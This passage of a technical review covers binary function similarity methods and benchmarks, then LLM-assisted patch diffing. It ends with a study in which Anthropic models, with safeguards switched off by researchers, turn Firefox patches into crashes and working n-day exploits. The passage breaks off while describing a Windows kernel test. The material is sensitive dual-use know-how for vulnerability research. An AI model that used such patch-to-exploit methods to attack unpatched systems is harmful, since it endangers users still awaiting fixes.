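Gemini, which Xu and colleagues published in 2017, was the first method to train a graph neural network for this task. It starts from the function's control-flow graph and describes each basic block by a few counts, such as the number of arithmetic instructions. The network turns these counts into a list of numbers for each block. Over several rounds, it updates each block's numbers using those of the neighbouring blocks, so after two rounds they also reflect blocks two steps away. It then combines the numbers for all the blocks into one embedding for the function.

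Gemini trains on pairs of functions rather than triplets. It passes both functions through the same network and adjusts the weights according to whether the functions are related. The counts that describe each block do not depend on registers, the order of instructions within the block, or the exact values of constants, and most of them mean much the same on different processors. But the method depends on the control-flow graph, so it can be less accurate when a compiler merges or duplicates blocks.

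Li and colleagues, from DeepMind and Google, published two more networks in 2019. One produces an embedding for each function, as Gemini does, but passes information between blocks differently. The other, the graph matching network, takes two functions at once. In each round it also compares every block of one function with the blocks of the other and passes on how much each block differs from its closest counterparts. If one version of a function contains an extra length check, the blocks of the check have no good counterpart, and the network can use this in its score.

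The matching network has an advantage in accuracy because a separate embedding has to summarize each function without information about the other. But the matching network's output depends on both functions, so it can't be calculated in advance, and the network has to run again for every stored function in each search. In one set of tests by Marcelli and colleagues, the matching network took 1,005 seconds and the embedding network took 117. The difference would be far greater in a search of millions of functions.

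### Networks that read code as text

Another group of methods borrows from language processing, with instructions as the words. Asm2Vec takes random paths through the control-flow graph and treats the instructions along each one as a sentence. It jointly learns embeddings for whole functions and for the parts of instructions by predicting each part from its surroundings, which requires no labelled pairs. Because the paths follow jumps, the order in which the compiler placed the blocks in memory doesn't matter. However, Asm2Vec was designed for one processor architecture at a time and needs a short training run for every new function.

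SAFE was designed to work across architectures. It gives each instruction an embedding, then feeds the embeddings in order to a recurrent network with an attention mechanism that gives some instructions more weight than others. It has trouble with instructions that did not occur in training. Marcelli and colleagues found that more than 70% of functions for 64-bit Intel-type processors contained at least one unknown instruction, even after SAFE had replaced specific constants and addresses with general symbols.

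Trex adds information about what instructions do. During its initial training, an emulator executes short stretches of code and records the values they produce. The network, a transformer like those behind modern language models, learns from these recordings together with the instructions. Different instructions with the same effect can then get similar embeddings. The emulator is needed only for the initial training, not for searching.

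jTrans (2022) is a transformer too, but it addresses a weakness of reading code from top to bottom. A jump may lead to an instruction hundreds of lines away, which looks unrelated in a plain text. jTrans encodes where each jump leads, and part of its initial training consists of predicting the targets of jumps.

Marcelli and colleagues timed most of these methods on a workstation with 80 virtual processor cores and one graphics card. The times below are for 100 functions, including the extraction of features:

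| Method | Input | What it leaves out or evens out | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCatalog | raw bytes | the position of a run of bytes | 0.9–1.1 |
| FunctionSimSearch | graphlets, mnemonics, constants | registers, strings, small constants | 3.3 |
| Gemini | graph with a few counts per block | order and exact form of instructions in a block | 7.2 |
| Li et al., embedding | graph with mnemonic counts | operands, order within a block | 1.7 |
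| Li et al., matching | two such graphs together | operands, order within a block | 1.8 |
| Asm2Vec | instructions along random paths | order of the blocks in memory | 8.5 |
| SAFE | first 150 or 250 instructions | specific constants and addresses | 1.5 |
| Trex | up to 512 tokens | different instructions with the same effect | 3.9 |

At these speeds, preparing a million functions for searching would take about four hours with SAFE and almost a day with Asm2Vec. Other steps often take longer than the neural network. Gemini spends nearly all its time extracting the counts, and Marcelli and colleagues found that simply counting mnemonics worked about as well and took less than a quarter of the time. The figure for the matching network covers only the pairs in the test, so it doesn't show how long a search would take.

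### Graphs of what the code computes

*Code is not natural language* (2024), the paper on HermesSim, rejects the comparison with text. Changing the order of words in a sentence usually changes its meaning, but a compiler can often swap two instructions or use a different register without changing the result. HermesSim therefore represents a function as a "semantics-oriented graph", in which the points stand for operations and values, and the connections record which operation uses which value and which operations must happen in a certain order. The graph omits the choice of register and the order of independent instructions, so neither reaches the neural network. *StrTune* (2024) also uses dependences between values to cut a function into slices.

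BSim (short for "behavioral similarity"), part of Ghidra since December 2023, uses a similar idea without a neural network. Quarkslab's *BSIM explained once and for all* describes how it works, based on the program's source code.

BSim begins with Ghidra's decompiler, which translates the instructions of any supported processor into a common language called p-code. The decompiler then removes details that don't affect the result. On Intel-type processors, for example, every arithmetic instruction sets six flags, such as whether the result was zero, and most programs never read most of them. It deletes the unread flags and the routine stack handling at the beginning and end of each function.

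This leaves a graph of values and the operations that produce them. BSim gives every value a hash based on its size and operation. Then, in each of three rounds, it mixes in the hashes of the operation's inputs. The final hash therefore describes a small expression, such as a sum of two products. The order of the inputs affects the hash for subtractions but not for additions. BSim also hashes the basic blocks according to how they connect, and combines these hashes with those of nearby calls, memory writes, branches and returns. The resulting list of hashes, with a count for any that repeat, is the function's feature vector.

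To compare two vectors, BSim gives common features less weight than rare ones. Adding two four-byte numbers happens in almost every program, while a particular combination of a shift, an XOR and a write to memory may be distinctive. The weights run from about 0.67 for the most common features to 1 for rare ones, with a bonus for features that a function contains more than once. The score is a cosine similarity:

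(sum of squared weights of the shared features) / (length of vector A × length of vector B)

where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of all its squared weights. Suppose two functions have four features each and share three, one of them very common with a weight of 0.67 and the others rare. The shared part is 0.67² + 1 + 1, or 2.45, and each function's total is 3.45. The score is 2.45 / (√3.45 × √3.45), or 0.71. If the functions shared the three rare features and differed in the common one, it would be 0.87.

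A high similarity score is weak evidence for very small functions, because they have few features. BSim therefore also calculates a confidence value, which has no upper limit and tends to be higher for functions that share many features. In *Assessing the Effects of Source Language on Binary Similarity Tools*, Doty and Kulkarni (2025) found pairs with a similarity below 0.2 and a confidence of 100 or more, and confidence was often the clearer sign of a real match. They also found BSim less precise on Rust than on C programs. BSim's table of common features lists only 1,000, and Ghidra's developers have not documented which programs they used to build the table.

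According to Ghidra's *Introduction to BSim*, the developers deliberately left constant values, register names and data types out of the feature vectors. Two functions that return `a + 1` and `a + 2` would therefore have the same vector. A fix that only lowers a limit would also leave the vector unchanged, and BinDiff's score misses such a fix too. This is reasonable in a tool for finding related functions, but an analyst who uses BSim to find a copy of a vulnerable function still has to check whether it has been fixed.

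Searching is fast once the vectors exist. The database uses locality-sensitive hashing, and Ghidra provides settings for up to 10 million or 100 million different vectors. Producing the vectors is slow because the decompiler has to process every function. Saul and colleagues report 24 and 28 minutes of computing per file.

### Searching in two stages

CEBin, by Wang and colleagues, combines the speed of embeddings with the accuracy of direct comparison. An embedding network first selects the 50 closest functions from the collection. A second network processes the new function together with each candidate and chooses among them. The amount of computation in the second stage depends on the number of candidates and hardly at all on the size of the collection.

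Both networks build on jTrans, but CEBin first translates the instructions into Binary Ninja's intermediate language, which removes many differences between processors. Unlike SAFE, it keeps strings and numbers, and it splits unfamiliar words into smaller known parts.

Wang and colleagues thought that earlier networks performed poorly on large collections because their training was too easy. A network trained to choose between only a few functions may not be able to pick the right one out of millions. CEBin therefore trains with thousands of negatives (functions that don't match) by storing the embeddings of 8,192 functions from earlier steps and reusing them. The network that produces these embeddings keeps 99% of its old settings at each update, so the stored embeddings don't go out of date too quickly. Wang and colleagues estimate that without this reuse they would have needed about 512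 graphics processors instead of eight.

With four million stored functions, a search takes 3.1 seconds, about two of them in the second stage. An embedding network alone can be much faster. The one by Li and colleagues took 0.04 seconds and Trex took 0.18, not counting the time to calculate the stored embeddings. But the second stage made the results much more accurate in the harder tests. With 10,000 candidates compiled for different processors and at different optimization levels, it raised the share of searches that ranked the correct function first from 47% to 87%. It cannot recover a function that the first stage left out, so when Wang and colleagues searched for vulnerable functions with up to 240 copies, they sent it 300 candidates instead of 50.

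CEBin truncates long functions, so it confused two OpenSSL functions, `ssl3_send_client_key_exchange` and `dtls1_send_client_key_exchange`, that are very similar up to the cutoff. It also confused `CRYPTO_realloc_clean`, which has a known vulnerability, with `CRYPTO_realloc`, which lacks three of its function calls. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a general similarity search cannot tell whether a function has been patched. A security patch may change a function less than switching compilers does, and the network is trained to ignore differences caused by the compiler.

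### Back to raw bytes

Saul and colleagues asked whether all this preparation was worth it. Like FCatalog, their network, REFuSe, takes only a function's bytes as input. It first replaces each byte with a learned list of numbers, since bytes with neighbouring values, such as 53 and 54, can mean very different things. Two convolutional layers then slide over the function and respond to short patterns of bytes. For each pattern, the network keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the function, so the pattern's position matters little. A final layer turns these responses into the embedding.

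REFuSe learns from triplets which bytes to ignore, with no built-in rules about addresses, registers or the order of blocks. Saul and colleagues trained it on about 83 million functions, which they produced by compiling C and C++ projects from GitHub with Microsoft's compiler in 17 configurations. Unlike Marcelli and colleagues, they left inlining on, so the training examples include functions changed by it.

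The network needs no decompiler, control-flow graph or list of mnemonics, so it avoids the step that takes most of the time in Gemini and BSim. In Saul and colleagues' tests, it was more accurate than its rivals on four of the five collections. It still needs the start and end of each function. Saul and colleagues got these from Ghidra for the malware in their tests, so an error in Ghidra's disassembly could give the network the wrong bytes.

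## What benchmarks of function similarity found, 2022–2026

The developers of these methods usually reported beating earlier ones, but they tested on different programs and used different scores. Outsiders often couldn't repeat the tests either. Marcelli and colleagues point out that developers had released tools to other researchers for only 12 of the 61 methods in Haq and Caballero's survey. Since 2022, several groups have each run many methods on the same data. Their rankings disagree, partly because they define success differently.

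### Three scores and a large haystack

Suppose an analyst searches for a copy of a known function among six candidates, only one of which comes from the same source code. A tool scores and sorts them:

| Rank | Score | Same source? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | no |
| 2 | 0.91 | yes |
| 3 | 0.72 | no |
| 4 | 0.55 | no |
| 5 | 0.31 | no |
| 6 | 0.12 | no |

Recall@1 is the share of searches in which the top result is correct. The reciprocal rank of a search is 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average over many searches. If a search puts the right function second, recall@1 is 0 and the reciprocal rank is 0.5. If another search puts the right function first, recall@1 for the two searches is 0.5 and the mean reciprocal rank is 0.75.

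AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a matching pair of functions gets a higher score than a non-matching pair. The right candidate in the table scores higher than four of the five wrong ones, so the AUC is 0.8. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect scoring would give 1.

AUC does not depend on how many wrong candidates there are, so it can be high even when most search results are wrong. A tool that accepts every true match and only 0.1% of unrelated functions has an AUC of at least 0.999. In a collection of a million functions with 20 true copies, it would return about 1,000 false matches, and only about 2% of its results would be right. For half of them to be right, it could accept at most one unrelated function in 50,000.

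Sorting the results is useful if the true copies are near the top. Recall@1 and mean reciprocal rank measure this, but both usually fall as the collection grows, so they mean little without the collection's size.

### Ten methods on the same data

Marcelli and colleagues compiled seven open-source projects, including OpenSSL and zlib, with eight compiler versions and five optimization levels for six types of processor. They adapted or rewrote nine methods to run on the same data, and the developers of a tenth ran it themselves. They computed AUC on 50,000 matching and 50,000 non-matching pairs in each task, and the ranking scores on searches with one right candidate and 100 wrong ones.

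These results exclude functions with fewer than five basic blocks, which were about two thirds of the total. `sumstore` and `absdiff` would both have been too small to include. Library recognizers also mislabel small functions most often, so accuracy on whole programs is probably lower than reported.

The two hashing tools, FCatalog and FunctionSimSearch, did well when only one compilation setting changed. These are the AUC scores for FCatalog with its longer hash and for FunctionSimSearch using only pieces of the control-flow graph:

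| What differs between the two builds | FCatalog | FunctionSimSearch |
|---|---|---|
| compiler version | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| optimization level | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| compiler | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 32-bit or 64-bit | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| processor architecture | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| any or all of these | 0.55 | 0.70 |

FCatalog compares raw bytes, so it was nearly perfect across compiler versions but slightly worse than guessing across architectures. It was barely better than guessing when all the settings could change together. Analysts often face this case, because they seldom know how a program was built.

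The neural networks coped better with the mixed task, although AUC makes some of them look much more useful than they are. The reciprocal ranks here count only the first ten results:

| Method | AUC | Recall@1 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph matching network (Li and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Graph embedding network (Li and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Gemini | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
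| SAFE | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| FunctionSimSearch | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| FCatalog | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

SAFE's AUC is only three points below the matching network's, but SAFE ranks the right function first only a fifth as often. It also does so less often than FunctionSimSearch, which has a far lower AUC. The matching network's AUC of 0.86 means that, on average, about 14 of the 100 wrong candidates outrank the right one. In 45% of searches none do, so the average for the remaining searches must be around 25.

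The tenth method, Tencent's CodeCMR, scored much higher, with an AUC of 0.98 and a recall@1 of 0.83, compared with a recall@1 of 0.52 for Li and colleagues' embedding network on the same subset of the data. CodeCMR also reads the strings and whole numbers in a function, which most of the other networks discard or generalize. Marcelli and colleagues considered it promising but wanted independent confirmation because Tencent's researchers had run the test themselves.

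### Looking for OpenSSL flaws in two routers

Marcelli and colleagues also tried a practical search. They took ten vulnerable functions from an old version of OpenSSL and looked for them in the software of two routers, a Netgear with an ARM processor and a TP-Link with a MIPS processor. Four of the functions were vulnerable in the Netgear. The table shows where each method ranked those four, depending on the processor for which the researchers had compiled the known copy:

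| Method | Known copy for 64-bit Intel-type processors | Known copy for ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Graph matching network | 1, 1, 30, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Graph embedding network | 9, 6, 1, 40 | 4, 1, 1, 44 |
| Trex | 10, 3, 1, 2 | 32, 4, 1, 2 |
| FunctionSimSearch, weighted | 1, 1, 3, 241 | 1, 1, 1, 851 |
| Gemini | 372, 6, 66, 60 | 356, 2, 1, 77 |
| FCatalog | 453, 868, 1156, 949 | 60, 1, 1, 87 |

With the Intel-type copy, weighted FunctionSimSearch had the best mean reciprocal rank, 0.58 against 0.54 for the matching network. But an analyst would have had to read 241 functions on its list to find all four flaws, compared with 30 for the matching network and 10 for Trex. Mean reciprocal rank rises far more when a function moves from second place to first than when it moves from 241st to 30th, so it suits an analyst who needs one good match better than one who needs to find every known flaw in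 a product.

FunctionSimSearch also had an advantage here, because its published weights had been tuned on OpenSSL. On the TP-Link router, the weighted version of FunctionSimSearch scored between 0 and 0.06, while the matching network scored 0.67 to 0.78. With so few vulnerable functions, one chance match or miss can change how the methods rank.

### Searching the whole collection

A pool of 101 candidates is tiny compared with a real program. Saul and colleagues object to candidate pools in principle, because a researcher can guarantee that the pool contains the right function only by knowing the answer in advance. On a collection of Windows libraries, the smallest of which contributed 217 functions, they found that a pool of 100 could raise a method's apparent performance by 53%. This is consistent with the results for jTrans, which ranked the right function first in 50% of searches among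 5,000 candidates and 76% among 100.

Their benchmark, REFuSe-Bench, therefore searches whole test sets. It also includes Windows programs and real malware, which earlier tests mostly lacked. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks. Some are ranges because the search stopped after 30 results, so the exact rank of a match further down is unknown.

| Test set | Functions | REFuSe | Graph embedding network | BSim | jTrans (pool of 10,000) |
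|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs from GitHub | 24.5 million | 0.61–0.62 | 0.26–0.28 | 0.16–0.19 | 0.26 |
| Windows malware | 2.4 million | 0.68 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.10 |
| Versions of seven Windows libraries | 107,000 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.11–0.14 | 0.38–0.41 | 0.58 |
| Linux builds from the 2022 study | 668,000 | 0.68 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.28–0.33 | 0.08 |
| Linux programs collected for jTrans | 4.8 million | 0.47–0.48 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.29–0.32 | 0.69 |

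The embedding network scored 0.52 on the 2022 data with 101 candidates, but only 0.05 to 0.08 with 668,000. Such a fall is unsurprising, because in a collection that large, even a right answer that beats 99.99% of the wrong candidates would have more than 60 ranked above it. Retraining the network on the Windows programs that Saul and colleagues had used for REFuSe hardly changed its results, so a lack of suitable training data doesn't explain the gap.

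REFuSe's score of 0.68 on Linux builds for several kinds of processor is more surprising, because it reads only raw bytes and was trained only on Windows programs. The scoring method probably helps. The test set contains many builds of each function, and any of them counts as a correct result, so REFuSe only needs to find the most similar build, perhaps one from the next version of the same compiler. Marcelli and colleagues accepted only one correct answer, which might be a build for a different processor.

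Each test resembles a different job. An analyst with a database of many library builds needs only the easiest match, as in REFuSe-Bench. Someone searching a router for one vulnerable function needs to find harder matches.

The malware score doesn't measure how well REFuSe identifies functions. Nobody had labelled the individual functions, so Saul and colleagues labelled each one with its malware family and counted a result as correct if it came from the same family. Matching two unrelated functions from one family would therefore count as correct, and matching two copies of a zlib function from different families would count as a mistake. The score may still be useful for grouping samples.

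### The same results with different labels

On the GitHub programs, Saul and colleagues also changed only the rule for what counts as the same function. One of their examples is `do_compare`, a C++ library function for comparing text, which programs can use with ordinary or wide characters. The network's output was the same in all four cases:

| What must agree for a match to count | Mean reciprocal rank |
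|---|---|
| name, data type and source project | 0.088 |
| name and source project | 0.130 |
| name and data type | 0.615 |
| name only | 0.731 |

Most of the increase comes from ignoring the project. Many projects contain the same library code, and the strictest rule counts a correct match between two copies of it as an error. But ignoring the project also makes any two functions called `main` count as the same. Saul and colleagues used the third rule for their main results because it was closest to the rules used for the other methods. On those programs, the relabelling changed REFuSe's score by more than the gap between it and any competing method, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing its labelling rule.

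### Code written independently for the same purpose

Fan, Won and colleagues (2026), in *EXHIB*, tested nine models on five collections. One contains ordinary open-source programs in many builds. The others contain firmware, malware compiled from its source code, deliberately obfuscated programs, and entries to programming contests. Obfuscation rewrites code to make it harder to analyse without changing what it does. The table gives the AUC scores of five of the models, with ranges where the researchers changed several settings separately:

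| Collection | HermesSim | Gemini | SAFE | Trex | FCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 0.96–1.00 | 0.79–0.98 | 0.78–0.93 | 0.76–0.99 | 0.44–0.99 |
| Firmware | 0.99–1.00 | 0.85–0.96 | 0.83–0.95 | 0.75–0.90 | 0.90–0.99 |
| Malware | 0.95–0.98 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.83–0.99 |
| Obfuscated programs | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Contest programs | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

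HermesSim, which compares graphs of what the code computes, is nearly perfect when both functions come from the same source. It does outperform the other methods, but its high AUC again obscures some failures. When the compiler, its version and the optimization level could all differ, its AUC was 0.97 but its recall@1 was 0.72.

Some of the obfuscation tests were also too easy to separate the methods. On functions obfuscated with Tigress, which rewrites source code, seven of the nine models had an AUC of 1.00, including FCatalog. FCatalog compares bytes, so the obfuscated functions very likely kept many of their original bytes. HermesSim's perfect score on obfuscators that work inside the compiler is better evidence that it can handle obfuscation, because FCatalog reached only 0.81 on those.

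On the contest programs, HermesSim fell to 0.70. Each matching pair there is two people's solutions to the same problem. In one problem, the program has to decide whether a train running between stations X and Y stops at station Z. One contestant wrote a loop that moves the train station by station, and another checked whether Z lies between X and Y. Both programs are correct, but they perform different operations, so HermesSim builds very different graphs for them.

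By Marcelli and colleagues' definition, these two programs are not similar, because they have different source code. Most of the analysts discussed here would not want a tool to match them. For someone labelling library functions, such a match would attach the name and documentation of code that the program does not contain. It would also rarely help someone looking for copies of a vulnerable function, because a programmer who wrote the function independently probably didn't make the same mistake. *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 highly ranked functions that were not copies of the vulnerable function in the search and found a similar flaw in only one.

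Matching by purpose would help an analyst learn roughly what an unfamiliar function does, such as sorting a list or calculating a checksum. It could also reveal that a malware author had rewritten an old tool from scratch. The contest programs are only a rough test of this ability because they are short and because Fan and colleagues divided them into training and test sets by entry, not by problem. A model could therefore train on some solutions to a problem and be tested on others, which is easier than recognizing a purpose absent from its training data.

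Fan and colleagues attribute Trex's good result on these programs to its use of recorded program behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because SAFE and Gemini had slightly higher AUC scores without running any code. Trex had the highest recall@1, at 0.34, but Gemini was close behind at 0.33.

### Language models and larger searches

Fan and colleagues left out methods based on large language models, whose results can depend on the model's version and the wording of the prompt. The model may also have already seen the test programs during training. Shi and colleagues had tested two language-model methods, CLAP and DEJINA, the year before. CLAP learns from assembly code paired with explanations in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues made DEJINA by further training a text-embedding model for source code on decompiler output.

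They compiled programs in 320 configurations and ran 1,000 searches per task, with one right answer in each. The figures below are recall@1 when all the settings could differ and inlining was on:

| Method | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| DEJINA | 84.7% | 77.8% |
| HermesSim | 81.4% | 75.0% |
| Graph matching network | 42.2% | 28.6% |
| Gemini | 12.3% | 9.7% |
| SAFE | 3.7% | 2.5% |

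DEJINA and HermesSim lost far less accuracy in the larger pool than the graph matching network did, so the collapse in REFuSe-Bench is not inevitable for methods that use more than raw bytes. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues tested REFuSe, and REFuSe-Bench did not include HermesSim, so it remains unclear whether REFuSe or HermesSim is better.

CLAP handles only one processor architecture, so it could not be tested on this task. It ranked the right function first in 75% of searches across optimization levels, but in only 25% when one function was 32-bit and the other 64-bit. Its developers trained it on programs that differed in compiler and optimization level, so it had not learned to ignore the differences in register names and addresses between 32-bit and 64-bit code.

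Inlining remained the main cause of failure for the two best tools, DEJINA and HermesSim. Shi and colleagues examined searches across optimization levels in which the right function was not among the first ten results. In over 80% of these failures, the compiler had inlined different functions into the two versions. On average, the code present in only one version equaled more than 70% of a function's length. When the compiler had inlined the same functions into both versions, neither tool failed. The tools also made some different mistakes, since DEJINA relies partly on strings and names that survive in the decompiled code and HermesSim on how values depend on each other. Combining their rankings raised recall@1 by about two points in a similar task.

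DEJINA is a specialized model based on technology from early 2024, so its results are a poor guide to what the large general models of late 2026 could do. There is little evidence about those models, and most of it concerns related tasks. *KEENHash* (Liu, 2025) used a language model's function embeddings to compare whole programs, making 5.3 billion comparisons in under seven minutes. Tools that match programs function by function would have needed at least 56 days. The method can show which programs are related, but an analyst would still have to find the functions they share.

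*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a test in which a language model uses Ghidra to find a function in a stripped binary from a written description. A small model with about seven billion parameters succeeded 62% of the time. Such a search could help an analyst who has no example of the function, but the test doesn't measure how reliably the model would recognize a recompiled copy. Shi and colleagues suggest having language models check the results of a similarity search, and say their preliminary experiments went well.

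### How much time a search saves

Shi and colleagues ran what is probably the most realistic search in these studies, on 58 firmware images from 13 manufacturers, which contained almost 3.7 million functions. They searched for 54 functions with known vulnerabilities, without knowing how the manufacturers had compiled their software. The first 50 results from DEJINA and HermesSim combined contained, on average, 92% of the known copies of each function. About 45% of the results were correct. The graph matching network's first 50 results contained only 22.5% of the copies.

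An analyst who read the first 50 results for all 54 functions would look at 2,700 functions, less than 0.1% of the collection. The 92% is probably too high, because Shi and colleagues looked for true copies only among functions with the right name and the first 100 results from each tool. They would have missed any nameless copy that every tool ranked below the top 100. Only 280 of the 500 copies they examined still had the flaw, so a copy is not necessarily dangerous.

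Checking the results also takes time. Three security experts spent over 300 hours examining more than 10,000 functions for this test, or a little under two minutes per function. At that rate, checking the 2,700 results would take about 80 hours, and reading the entire collection would take over 100,000. It would be fairer to compare against an analyst who searches for distinctive strings and checks library version numbers, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

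Nobody appears to have published an experiment that times analysts with and without a similarity tool. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) followed 16 practitioners but did not measure how effective their methods were. It cites an earlier study in which people took an average of 39 minutes to answer common questions about decompiled malware snippets of fewer than 150 lines. A correct label on such a function might save most of that time.

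Multiplying those minutes by the number of labelled functions would greatly overstate the saving, though. The 16 practitioners began with an overview of the program, then read closely only the functions that seemed most likely to matter. They would have skipped many library functions anyway, so a label saves time mainly when it stops them reading a function that looked interesting.

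## Automating the reading of security patches, 2008–2026

Binary diffing gives an analyst a list of changed functions, but not the reason for each change. Most of the changes have nothing to do with security, and the list can be long. *Patch Wednesday* (Dahan, 2025) reports that one Microsoft update in May 2025 modified 3,791 functions in the Windows kernel. Reading them all would take more than 100 hours at just under two minutes each, the pace of the experts who checked search results for Shi and colleagues.

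Researchers have tried to automate the step from this list to the flaw since at least 2008. That year, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues reported in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that they had generated exploits for five Microsoft programs from their patches. Many patches add a check on a program's input. The method looks for an input that fails the new check, because the unpatched program will accept it and may then misbehave. The blog post *Thoughts on Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2009) points out that this doesn't work for other kinds of repair. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) says the "exploits" were not working attacks, because the method automated only one of the many steps needed to produce an attack. Brumley and colleagues also concluded that if a company distributes a patch gradually, people who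 receive it early can use it to attack those who are still waiting.

### From an update to an explanation

Akamai, which sells security services, has automated more of the process for Microsoft's monthly updates. Its system, PatchDiff-AI, works in five stages:

1. It collects what Microsoft has published about a vulnerability, such as its type and the part of Windows it affects.
2. It downloads the update and reconstructs the affected files as they were before and after.
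3. A language model picks the files most likely to contain the flaw, using a database that describes what each Windows file does.
4. The system disassembles both versions of those files, and BinDiff pairs their functions and marks the changed ones.
5. A language model reads the decompiled code of the suspicious functions, compares several possible explanations and writes a report on the cause of the flaw, with a confidence score.

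The third stage is necessary because a Windows update changes so many files. In *The Mythos We Have At Home*, Holmwood (2026) counted over 28,000 file changes in one update. Holmwood built a similar pipeline and spent about $300 on language models. The second stage can fetch the wrong earlier version of a program, as Holmwood's pipeline did, so that the comparison includes changes the update did not make. The pipeline found a real flaw, but Holmwood at first mistook it for a different one.

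Dahan ran PatchDiff-AI on three months of updates from 2025. It produced 131 reports, which cost $0.14 each on average and at most $1.43. He checked some of them by hand and found that the system had picked the right file in 88.6% of cases, the right function in 83.9% and the right cause in 71.4%. He doesn't explain how he selected the reports he checked, so the rates for all 131 may differ. He estimates that the model is right about 96% of the time when it receives the right code, but the rates above imply about 85% (71.4 divided by 83.9), so his estimate must leave out some further failures.

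In one successful case, the system narrowed the changes in the Windows file-system driver to 17 and found the faulty function in a few minutes. Dahan thinks this would have taken hours by hand, though he didn't time anyone doing it.

The system failed on the kernel update with 3,791 modified functions. With so many changes, BinDiff paired unrelated functions, and the language model then tried to explain their differences as a repair. Its confidence was only 0.2, so readers had some warning. Microsoft's description of the flaw was also vague. In another update, Microsoft gave the same general description to five flaws in the component that draws the desktop, and the system traced three of them to the same function.

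For a flaw in a Windows logging driver, the system identified the right function in about two minutes, but one wrong sentence in its report about how to trigger the flaw led Dahan to investigate something irrelevant. He still crashed the driver within a few hours, and concluded that the model had done most of the work but needed close supervision from an experienced researcher.

### How high the vulnerable function ranks

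An analyst who will check the results mainly needs the vulnerable function to be near the top of the list. In *Vulnerability Discovery with LLM-Powered Patch Diffing* (2025), Bishop Fox, another security services company, measured how high a language model ranked the vulnerable functions. Its researchers chose four severe vulnerabilities and used Binary Ninja and BinDiff to extract the changed functions. The model suggested a name for each function, summarized its purpose and the changes to it, and then ranked the functions by how well these summaries fitted the vendor's security advisory.

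The researchers tested three of Anthropic's Claude models, with nine or ten runs for each model and vulnerability. The table shows how many runs put a vulnerable function in the top five, and the average cost of a run:

| Vulnerability | Changed functions | Haiku 3.5 | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information disclosure | 27 | 10 of 10, $0.72 | 10 of 10, $2.71 | 10 of 10, $2.70 |
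| Format string | 134 | 0 of 10, $0.43 | 10 of 10, $1.71 | 10 of 10, $1.66 |
| Authorization bypass | 1,424 | 7 of 9, $9.26 | 10 of 10, $35.52 | 0 of 10, $34.71 |
| Stack overflow | 708 | 0 of 9, $5.77 | 0 of 10, $22.30 | 0 of 10, $21.79 |

Bishop Fox emphasizes a looser result, that a vulnerable function ranked in the top 25 for two thirds of the combinations of model and vulnerability. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because the first case had only 27 functions to rank, two of them vulnerable. A random order would almost always put at least one of the two in the top 25, and would put one in the top five about a third of the time.

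The authorization bypass is much better evidence. Sonnet 3.7 ranked a vulnerable function in the top five of 1,424 in every run, taking 42 minutes on average. But the newer Sonnet 4 took almost seven hours per run and never ranked one in the top 25. Bishop Fox concluded that more powerful models tend to do better, but these results only partly support that.

The stack overflow was difficult because most of the 708 changes came from stack canaries, guard values that a compiler places beside a function's local variables so that the program can detect an overflow before the function returns. Adding canaries changes a function's code, so the diff included many functions whose source may not have changed. The advisory also contained little useful information. Every run failed at first. After the researchers told the models to ignore canaries, Haiku 3.5 ranked the vulnerable function in the top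 25 in seven of nine runs, but the other two models still never did.

The Akamai and Bishop Fox studies both rely on the vendor's description of the flaw. The results might be much worse for repairs the vendor doesn't announce, like those in the recalled brake controllers. The models in both studies are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

### From a patch to a working exploit

An attacker has to do more than find the repaired function. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested how much of this work language models can do on their own in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026). An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that has a patch, but the patch has not yet been installed on every machine. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the models they tested, and they switched off the safeguards on the publicly available models.

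Their first test used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Because Firefox is open source, the models received the source code changes, along with builds from before and after each patch. They had no internet access and did not see the security advisories. Six models each had three attempts at each flaw.

The models first had to produce a file that crashed the old build but not the new one, which showed that they had found the right flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 managed this for 2 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11, and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, for 14. Mythos Preview needed about 12 minutes for its first crash and less than 40 for the first 13, while the last took about three hours. In a separate test with 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws and Opus 4.8 on one.

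Next, the models had to turn a crash into an exploit that could read a secret file outside the area where Firefox confines JavaScript. Mythos Preview succeeded for eight flaws, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 succeeded for two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for one each, and the other models for none.

The second test is closer to binary diffing. It covered 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft fixed in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. An attacker with an ordinary account on a machine could use any of them to gain more control. The models received the old and new binaries, Microsoft's public list of function names, a decompilation from Ghidra, a list of changed functions from ghidriff, and Microsoft's advisory. They again had three attempts per flaw.

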